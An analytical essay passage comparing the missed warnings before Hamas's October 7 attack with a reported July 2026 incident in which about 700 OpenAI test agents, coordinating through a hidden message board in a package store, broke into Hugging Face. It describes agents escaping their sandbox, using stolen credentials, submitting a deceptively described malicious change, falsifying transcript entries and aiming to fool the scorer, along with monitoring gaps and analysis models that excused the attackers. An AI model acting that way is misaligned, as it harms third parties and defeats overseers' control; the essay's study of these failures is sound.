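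Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who later discussed the plan took it for a guide to building up Hamas's forces, not something Hamas was about to do. In November 2022 Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza front, devoted one page of a 60-page document to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". The most extreme attack the command had prepared for involved several dozen men crossing at six to eight points.

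Some people who needed the plan did not get it before the attack. Herzi Halevi, who had commanded Military Intelligence and Southern Command before becoming chief of staff in January 2023, has said that he first heard of the plan in late October 2023, after the war had begun. Shlomi Binder, who headed the Operations Division at the time of the attack, was never briefed on it either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*.

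Some of the officers who read the 2022 version weren't told about the 2018 material. The document looked new and rather grandiose to them, but Hamas had been refining the idea for years. People familiar with the Numa team's discussions told Ynetnews that commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known this history.

### "Completely imaginary"

In July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200 reported that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel had detailed Hamas attack plans a year ago, dismissed them* reports that the men in the exercise used the same Quran quotation that opened the Jericho Wall document. A colonel who received the analyst's report called the scenario "totally imaginative" and recommended waiting patiently. Colleagues sided with the analyst, and one reminded the others that the Yom Kippur War of 1973, in which Egypt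 and Syria surprised Israel, had also seemed imaginary beforehand.

On September 19 Unit 8200 issued a dossier on Hamas's training for a large invasion. Hamas fighters had rehearsed raids on towns and army posts, and had studied how to hold hostages and when to kill them. Fabian reports in *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF* that a non-commissioned officer in the unit, known publicly as "V", then emailed several officers that "the sword is coming". She argued that Hamas now had forces that had practised the plan and could carry it out when ordered. Since there would probably be too little time to prevent an attack, she urged the officers to plan how to limit the damage. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer answered that her scenario was "completely imaginary".

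(The two replies are so alike that the reports may describe one exchange and date it differently.)

V's dated email shows that the evidence could be read correctly without hindsight. She did so before the attack and told people who could have acted. Her request was also modest, since even an officer who thought an invasion had only a one-in-twenty chance could have wanted a plan for it, given how many people lived near the fence.

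Her case was weakest on timing. Hamas's exercises showed that it could attack, but not that it soon would, because armies often practise for wars they don't start. Investigators later learned that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, around holidays in the spring of 2022 and 2023, and that Israeli intelligence hadn't noticed either time. If an analyst had detected those preparations and warned of an attack, the warning would have looked like a false alarm when no attack came.

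### The view from the border

Surveillance soldiers at Nahal Oz, a base about a kilometre from Gaza, reported unusual activity at least three months before the attack. They watched Hamas men train several times a day, dig holes and place explosives along the border. The soldiers said nobody who received their reports acted on them. Fabian writes that the same divisional intelligence officer reportedly dismissed their observations as unimportant. The Turgeman committee confirmed that the soldiers had spotted signs of enemy activity well before the war.

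The observers' reports and V's analysis supported each other. V had a document that described a breach of the fence, and the observers could see men preparing the ground beside it. Nothing in the published findings suggests that anyone compared the two. The placing of explosives by the fence was ambiguous because violent protests were frequent there, and the army determined only later that the protests had served as cover for the work.

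### The last night

The army's investigators counted at least five warning signs on the evening and night of October 6, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. They included suspicious rocket movements and the activation of dozens of mobile phone SIM cards. Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* reports that the cards, some of them Israeli, were for members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force.

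Officers found an innocent explanation for each sign. Earlier SIM card activations by Hamas had turned out to be exercises. Details leaked from an Israeli cabinet meeting the previous week had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, which gave Hamas a reason to be on alert. Some signs were reassuring. The weekly border riots didn't happen that Friday, and a duty intelligence officer told investigators that he'd had nothing to write in his daily report.

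It is still unclear how unusual the SIM cards were. According to the Shin Bet's summary, reported by Michigan Public (2025), Hamas activated 45 cards, and agents dismissed them because it had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier. But Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that there were far more cards this time, across a wider area. The cards alone were weak evidence if the Shin Bet is right, whereas Israel Hayom's account would mean that officers compared the night with a precedent that didn't match.

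Explaining away each sign separately also understates their combined weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds were 1 to 99 that Hamas was preparing an attack rather than an exercise, and that each of the five signs was twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise. One sign raises the probability of an attack from 1 percent to about 2 percent, which is easy to dismiss. Five independent signs raise the odds to 32 to 99, a probability of about 24 percent.

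The signs weren't independent. A faithful rehearsal of the attack would also have involved phones, rockets and alerted units, so all five signs together might have barely changed the odds of a real attack. Officers perhaps had no way to tell a rehearsal from the real thing that night, but they could still have prepared for both.

At 3:03 a.m. on October 7, the Shin Bet told other security bodies that the phone activity, with other signs, could point to an offensive. Around 4:30 it sent a team south that was far too small to stop an invasion. Halevi and Finkelman, who by then led Southern Command, left the readiness of the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers unchanged. Israel Hayom (2026) reports that Finkelman had told colleagues they were acting cautiously to avoid revealing to Hamas what Israel could detect, and because they feared a miscalculation. The army's investigators later concluded that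 commanders could have raised readiness without compromising their sources.

Secrecy also kept the evidence from being combined. The air force had noticed irregularities of its own and passed them to Military Intelligence. Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025) reports that Military Intelligence did not tell the air force about the SIM cards. The head of the air force received no briefing, and Binder heard of the unusual activity at 2:30 a.m., five hours after the first signs.

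The investigators thought an alert would probably have followed if a single authority had had all the information. Finkelman's case makes this less certain. At the 2022 meeting, he had warned that Hamas could achieve surprise by disguising an attack as a drill, or if Israel mistook its heightened readiness for a response to an Israeli threat. In October 2023 he knew about both the plan and the SIM cards and had himself warned of this kind of mistake, yet Israeli commanders still made it. Halevi's case better supports the investigators' view, because he had to interpret the SIM cards without ever having heard of Jericho Wall.

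| What Israel held | Who saw it | How they judged it | Stage of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early material on the plan, 2016 to 2018 | Military Intelligence and army planners | A threat to study | Action; later retrieval |
| The detailed plan, 2022 | Many senior officers, but not Halevi or Binder | A long-term ambition | Recognition, passing on and action |
| The analyst's warnings, July to September 2023 | The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, among others | Imaginary | Recognition, by the recipient |
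| The border observers' reports, 2023 | The Gaza Division | Unimportant | Recognition, by the recipient |
| The signs of the last night | Shin Bet, Southern Command and the chief of staff, but not the head of the air force | An exercise or a defensive alert | Recognition, then passing on |
| Preparations by ordinary Hamas fighters on October 6 | Nobody | | Collection |

The last row is there because Unit 8200 had for years focused on Hamas's senior leaders and, by policy, did not actively monitor junior commanders. Investigators described the army as "deaf and blind" to the hundreds and then thousands of men who learned of the attack in the final hours before it began. The Turgeman committee still found that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. Both findings can be true, since the army already had enough intelligence to justify an alert and could have had much more.

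V's warning shows a gap in the five stages, which treat recognition as a single event. She recognised what the exercises meant and passed it on, but the officer who read her email had to recognise it again, working from a summary and his own beliefs about Hamas. His commander would have had to do the same. A correct reading can be lost at any of these steps, even when everyone receives the message.

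### The belief that Hamas was deterred

The army's main explanation is that its officers believed Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one. In its summary, reported in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the army also says Hamas reinforced this belief through deception. Israel had hoped to reduce the group's motivation to fight by improving living conditions in Gaza, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

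There is good evidence for this explanation. The belief explains why officers kept choosing the harmless interpretation of different kinds of evidence, from a written plan to phone activity. According to Kan, it lasted through three chiefs of staff. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. Like the structured techniques, the red teams were meant to counter fixed beliefs, but they repeated this one. At the end of September they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the group's leader in Gaza, was behaving pragmatically and didn't want escalation.

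The belief was less foolish than it looks now. Saad, who had drawn up the plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas, so an Israeli analyst who reasoned that Hamas would be mad to try it agreed with him. The mistake was to treat a sensible guess about Sinwar's intentions as settled, and then to defend the border as though Hamas also lacked the capability to attack.

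A shared belief is also a convenient explanation for an institution to give, because it spreads the blame over everyone. It doesn't explain why nobody carried out Finkelman's July 2022 order, or why a new chief of staff took office without hearing of the plan. The Turgeman committee listed the army's organisational culture and its neglect of Jericho Wall as separate causes, which seems right.

### Machines and Arabists

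Numa has criticised the army's reliance on technology. He said he was shocked to find serious people in the units who thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture, according to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026). The army's own summary acknowledged that deep familiarity with the enemy's worldview had declined. Binder, who now runs Military Intelligence, found that the directorate had done no adequate military research on Hamas, according to Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*.

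These are two different complaints, and the evidence is much better for the loss of expertise than for harm done by software. Numa's speech described what people believed, and he gave it before his team had published anything. No public finding identifies a message that a machine transcribed wrongly or that an Arabist would have caught. The Turgeman committee's six main causes don't include technology. Unit 8200, the most technical part of Israeli intelligence, both obtained the plan and employed the person who understood it.

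Software may still have done harm indirectly. The investigation of the night before the attack found that the abundance of information had blurred the line between the units that collected it and the teams that analysed it. It also found that remote work over encrypted systems had led intelligence centres to forward material without analysing it. If so, officers could have received every report without anyone being responsible for interpreting them.

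### A route for dissent

On October 4, 2026, as the army closed its investigations, Eyal Zamir, Halevi's successor, gave V a certificate of appreciation. According to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026), he praised her "intellectual courage" and condemned "the suppression of critical thinking". V had been isolated. According to testimony to the Numa team, only two or three relatively junior non-commissioned officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

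Her unit issued the dossier, her email reached several officers, and at least one of them replied, so the record doesn't show that anyone silenced her. She seems to have lacked a way to bypass a superior who disagreed. Bypassing him might not have been enough, because most of the senior officers who knew the plan shared his opinion. Halevi is the most interesting exception, since he had never had the chance to form a view of the plan.

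Zamir dismissed the divisional intelligence officer and several others. The officer challenged his dismissal in court and lost. *IDF formally dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over failures preceding Oct. 7* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the judges ruled on whether the process was lawful, which leaves open how much of the failure was his. Zegart argues that others in the same posts before September 11 would probably have made similar mistakes. Her argument applies with some force to this officer, because nearly all his superiors shared his view.

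Better search software would have helped only a little here. It could have shown the 2018 material to the officers who read the 2022 plan, and that might have brought a few more companies to the border. It could not have helped V, who had already found the document, matched it to the exercises and told the right people.

An army could instead require someone outside the chain of command to review any warning of a mass attack that a superior rejects. In September 2023, such a reviewer would have had a specific plan, a matching set of exercises and reports of explosives at the fence. Senior officers would have more alarms to consider, but the published findings don't show how many more, because nobody has counted the other warnings junior analysts sent in those years that came to nothing.

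## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: reading the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, which recorded their commands and the reasoning they wrote. This gave OpenAI a much better view of the agents than Israeli officers had of Hamas, whose intentions they had to guess. OpenAI still took nine days from the break-in to connect it with its own agents.

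The attack grew out of a test. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent had to use the flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

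Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They could all reach a shared store of software packages, and some found that they could leave messages there in folder names. The main message board began late on July 8 with one agent's request for ideas. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

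On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The break-in began early the next morning. About 700 agents joined it, including more than 90 percent of those already active on the board. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories before the company shut them out on July 13. Roughly 95 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

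### Signs from May onward

The first signs had appeared in OpenAI's records two months earlier. On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files it couldn't reach. It tried to get internet access through the package store, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database wrote a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day, and the store gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents were using information from it to get onto the internet.

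OpenAI's report mentions nobody who noticed the first notes when they appeared. From late May, however, staff saw parts of what was happening.

| Date | What the records showed | Who noticed at the time | Stage of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 to 13 | Agents probed the package store and left notes for each other | Nobody, as far as the report shows | Retrieval |
| Around May 26 | An agent used the board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | Probably passing on |
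| June 27 | Agents in an ExploitGym test were scanning the network and using the store as a message board | On-call security staff | Action |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of the store | Incident responders | Recognition and passing on |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Nobody | Retrieval |

The best opportunity to intervene came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert about the scanning. Responders traced it to the right test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. Responders discovered the administrator accounts, rebuilt the store, removed a shared login and blocked the loophole the agents had used. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or how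 much the agents' messages mattered. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt store a day later.

So some staff knew about the board more than a week before the restart, but the people in charge didn't. Halevi was similarly unaware of the Jericho Wall plan. OpenAI's staff also seem to have treated the July compromise mainly as a software fault. They fixed the fault, but the agents were still inclined to look for another one. OpenAI acknowledges something close to this in its report, where it explains that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

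Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The argument that the warning signs were clear only in hindsight is reasonable for the May notes. Agents often cheat on their tasks, so a request for a missing file would have looked like another minor case. The argument is weaker for June 27, because responders had identified the test, the board and the route into the network two weeks before the attack. A fuller judgment would require knowing how many similar alerts led to nothing serious, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

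After the attack, OpenAI used software to review the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs, and found a trend in its training records that nobody had looked for. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work rather than research.

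OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it's a weak test, because the company expanded its monitoring in response to this incident and gives no false alarm rate. An alarm also did little good on June 27. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is false, which addresses that problem more directly.

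OpenAI learned of its role partly by accident. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On July 19 a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

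### Sixty-five thousand hours of reading

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

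They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, which the agents had split to fit into folder names. About 63,000 entries were complete messages.

A rough estimate shows why they couldn't simply read it all. Suppose the average transcript contains one million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need:

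$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{250 \times 60} = 65{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

That is 31 years of 40-hour weeks. One transcript would take 50 hours to read. If all three investigators had read for ten hours on each of their six days, they would have finished between three and four transcripts.

The true figure is probably higher, because many transcripts ran to several million tokens. The text is also much harder to read than ordinary prose. For example, the message that opened the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. It came from an agent whose assigned flaw couldn't reveal the secret string, because the program threw away the output.

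At 15 seconds per message, three people could have read all 63,000 messages in a little over two weeks. But many messages were hard to understand without the transcript of the agent that wrote them, which might show what the agent was replying to or which project it was working on.

With software, the investigators were no longer limited by how fast people can read. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to go through 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. They used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $6 for each hour in the estimate, although the software went through the transcripts many times.

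### Finding the missing transcripts

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data, so they had to work out what was missing and request it. For the first two visits, they relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address, the vulnerabilities the agents had used and the name of the folder that held the board. Most of these were terms that someone would choose only after learning about the attack. Like the narrow searches in the Ariane experiment, OpenAI's searches could return plenty of relevant material and still miss most of what mattered.

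To measure the gap, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to agents in the set. The true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, but the result still indicated that the set was badly incomplete. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and matched 25 percent of them. Allowing for matches it had missed, it estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of agent activity.

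For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the name of the board's folder followed by "zz", the letters the agents began their messages with. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

The investigators repeated the check with another 100 random messages. For 93 of them, an analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message. It matched six more to an agent in the set, or to a script that such an agent had written, without finding the action. It couldn't trace the remaining message. (The report's table of these results adds up to 101.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, they estimated that they could read a little over 90 percent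 of the activity.

One miss in 100 is strong evidence of good coverage, though true coverage could be as low as about 95 percent. The method works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Every message on the board had an author, so a message whose author was not in the set pointed to a missing transcript. Blair and Maron had no second record of this kind.

The check has limits. Agents that posted often dominate a random sample of messages, so the check would provide little information about an agent that joined the attack but rarely wrote. It also couldn't detect conversations in other channels. The investigators found that agents had used several of these, and believe they carried a small minority of the relevant messages. An analysis agent did the tracing, so any false matches would have made coverage look better than it was.

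The larger set allowed the investigators to correct at least one serious misreading. Many messages mentioned "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase in one of the agents' projects. The writers' transcripts showed that it was usually the name of an agent. That agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Someone who read only the first set could have studied the attack closely without learning that this agent had coordinated much of the work before it.

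The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which made it hard to establish which agents had influenced which. The investigators estimated the times from clock readings that agents happened to encounter, for example in a web server's response. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from the others. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few clock readings.

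### How the analysis agents worked

Analysis agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators chose twelve behaviours to look for, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or trying to warn a human. For each behaviour, the model read all the transcripts in sections and listed relevant entries, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, looked up the surrounding passages and wrote a report. The investigators read what they could of these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

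The search for attempts to warn humans returned ten possible cases, few enough for a person to examine. Three to six of them were real, and in those an agent had considered reporting what was going on, but none had tried to. A larger number of cases would have led to a very different conclusion.

Other searches produced too much text. The investigators had little time to read the final analysis for three of the twelve, which covered joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. In total, the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. At two minutes a page, one person could read a thousand pages in about 33 hours. Checking them would take far longer, because a single sentence might be based on several passages in a transcript of a million tokens or more.

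Woods and colleagues had warned in 1998 that giving some of the reading to software was a limited solution. In this case it reduced the material enormously, but what remained still overloaded the investigators. They acknowledge that in practice they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the errors were mechanical. While preparing an early chart, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. In an open-ended search for interesting behaviour, many of the claims turned out to be unsupported when checked. A person who knows what to look for can catch such mistakes by counting records or opening the source.

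A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

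The second reader therefore moved further from the truth. Two screens are a weak check when they share errors, as these did because both readers apparently used the same model. A review by a different company's model might have helped, as might a fixed instruction that approval from another agent doesn't count as permission. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their instructions, but they think prompting could only partly solve the problems.

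The choice of model raised another difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and about 120 of the transcripts came from agents that used it. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have detected a lie. This concern is less well supported than the others, because the known errors look like carelessness and excessive charity, neither of which requires an intention to mislead.

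The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. About 7 percent contained some falsified entries, all of them small-scale tests as far as the investigators could tell. The first search for deception missed these entries. A later search designed to find them turned up 96 transcripts with clear evidence but still missed several cases that the investigators discovered in other ways. Good coverage of the transcripts didn't guarantee that the searches would find what was in them. The team had used its random messages to measure its coverage of the transcripts, but it had no comparable measure of how much most of the twelve searches missed.

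Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. The reading estimate supports the second view. Without AI, three people could have read a sample of messages and parts of a few transcripts. They would have learned that the board existed and that agents had used it to plan the attack, but they could hardly have established how many joined or traced projects that ran through hundreds of transcripts.

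Some findings deserve more trust than others. The number of messages and the coverage figure rest on simple counts or on a check that someone could repeat. The finding that about 700 agents joined the attack depends on a model's classification, but joining is fairly easy to classify because it leaves commands behind.

The finding that agents very rarely wrote about hiding from humans, as opposed to automated checks, is less certain, because a charitable reader would miss such statements. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which gives the finding some support, but OpenAI relied on automated review too. The investigators say their searches can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

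### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The formal period began on June 26, but nearly all the records were from July 7 or later. The agreement left out the message boards of May and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network, which continued until July 19. It also left out how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how well the company responded, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

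As a result, the public account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI. No outsider has examined who saw the board in May, what the on-call staff wrote on June 27, or what the leaders knew when they restarted the tests. Wijk and colleagues had much less freedom than the Webster Commission had at the FBI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published word for word, so they paraphrased others. The investigators also couldn't run new experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. A company that has these powers and decides whether to invite the same people again has a lot of influence over an outside report.

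The investigators disclosed most of these problems themselves. They had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They accepted the free credits but no payment. They admit that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by the knowledge that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their claims.

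OpenAI's conduct during the investigation also counts in its favour. The original plan was for a single two-day visit. When the investigators reported that their transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI checked, confirmed this and supplied a far better set. The investigators needed the second and third visits to find the falsified entries and understand how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI's response addresses the worry about missing data fairly well for the week of the attack, but not for the weeks before it.

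### What Hugging Face's records could confirm

Hugging Face had its own logs, which OpenAI didn't control. Besides the two cancelled credentials, its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account that the agents had used to store files. The date on which it cut off the intruders also agrees with the transcripts. Two companies had started from different records and reached the same events, which is good evidence that OpenAI identified the right agents. (Most of these details come from OpenAI's report, however.)

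OpenAI revised its public account as it learned more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI added a disclosure about the limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections are valuable because they preserve what an organisation knew and what changed.

Hugging Face's logs were less useful for explaining why the agents attacked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. The article reported that the agents were trying to get the test answers from Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation.

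Wijk and colleagues disagree and think most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had an analysis agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or runs for about 30.

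These figures alone are inconclusive, because most agents had both motives and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. But the order of events supports them. Within hours of the board's creation, and two days before the break-in, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret strings for their tasks. They didn't submit the strings because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

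## Tests of AI systems that read agent transcripts

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack caught some of their analysis agents' mistakes, but they couldn't measure how much most of their searches had missed, because nobody knew everything the transcripts contained. Other researchers have tested AI readers on transcripts in which somebody had already found or planted faults. The results depend heavily on what the reader is asked to find. In one test, a model was almost perfect at noticing that an agent had refused its task, but models are much worse at finding the step that made a run fail.

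### How the tools work

Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, is a typical transcript-reading tool. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a common search goes like this:

1. A database query selects the transcripts, for example 100 runs of one model.
2. A language model reads each transcript separately and answers the same question about it. One of Transluce's examples asks whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, which ones and why.
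3. The model then receives all 100 answers at once and groups them, for instance by the cause of the error.

Docent can turn the results into a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends using the list of steps as an audit trail, but warns that each step can cite only what it received directly. In the example, the third step received answers, not transcripts, so it would not reveal whether the model had misread a transcript in the second step. A person would have to follow the trail back to the original passage to find such a mistake.

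*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting transcripts that are too long for a model to read reliably in one go, because models tend to overlook items in the middle of a long text. The guide uses Inspect Scout, a free tool that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the software group Meridian Labs.

Splitting a transcript can separate an action from the context needed to judge it. If a tool cuts the invented billing transcript after step 213, the second part shows an agent logging in as "maria", but not that it found her password in an old backup folder. A model that reads only this part has the same problem as the FBI's San Diego readers, who judged Hasan's messages one at a time.

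The guide also describes stranger errors: a model may carry on with the agent's task instead of grading it, or report a passage that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest making the model cite the relevant lines, which reduces invented passages and lets a person check the model's claims. They also warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, so a grade may depend on which model reads which agent's work.

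### Did the agent refuse?

In the guide's main example, a model had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether the score reflected its ability. They read some transcripts and found that the agent had sometimes declined to take a step because it was "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, much as the lawyers' searches had missed the "unfortunate situation".

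The researchers had a language model read each transcript and choose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) or persistent refusal. They kept the transcripts whole because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

To check the labels, a researcher classified a set of transcripts by hand. On 400 samples the model's F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect:

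$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The model also chose the right one of the four labels 99 percent of the time. (The guide names GPT-5 as the model under test in one sentence and credits the score to Sonnet 4 in the next.)

The F1 score, which is close to 1, measures how well the model's labels agree with one researcher's. It can be high even when the definition behind those labels leaves out something important. While reviewing the results, the team noticed agents that had given up and claimed the exercise was impossible. The definition of an indirect refusal didn't mention this behaviour, so the team added it.

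### Which step caused the failure?

The most widely used test of this harder question is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together. As *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) explains, each run has a label for its decisive step, the earliest critical error that caused the failure. The collection has two parts, one with agent teams assembled by software and one with teams designed by people.

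*FALAT* (2026) reports some of the better results so far. Its method, which traces how later steps depended on earlier ones, found the exact step in 46.0 percent of the first set and 29.1 percent of the second. The table compares these figures with earlier results, but small differences mean little because the figures come from separate experiments.

| Method | Exact step, software-assembled teams | Exact step, human-designed teams |
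|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 without special tools | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The original study, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), tested three ways for a model to read a log: all at once, step by step until it saw a mistake, or by repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was an even harder test. People annotated its 148 transcripts. They marked 841 errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent.

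The strongest models of autumn 2026 are well ahead of all these models and might do better. Greater size alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, since the larger models' results in FALAT's comparison still varied erratically between the two sets.

Models are much better at identifying which agent caused a failure than which step did. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of the runs by human-designed teams but the right step in only 6.9 percent. Part of the gap arises because these runs involved fewer than six agents on average but many more steps. Even so, a summary that names the right agent may give the wrong reason for the failure, and a developer who relied on it could change something that hadn't caused the problem.

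Exact accuracy is a harsh standard for a tool that assists a person. If the tool points to step 41 and the error is at step 43, anyone who opens the transcript at step 41 will probably see the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another test of this kind, therefore also counts answers within a fixed number of steps of the label.

### How good are the right answers?

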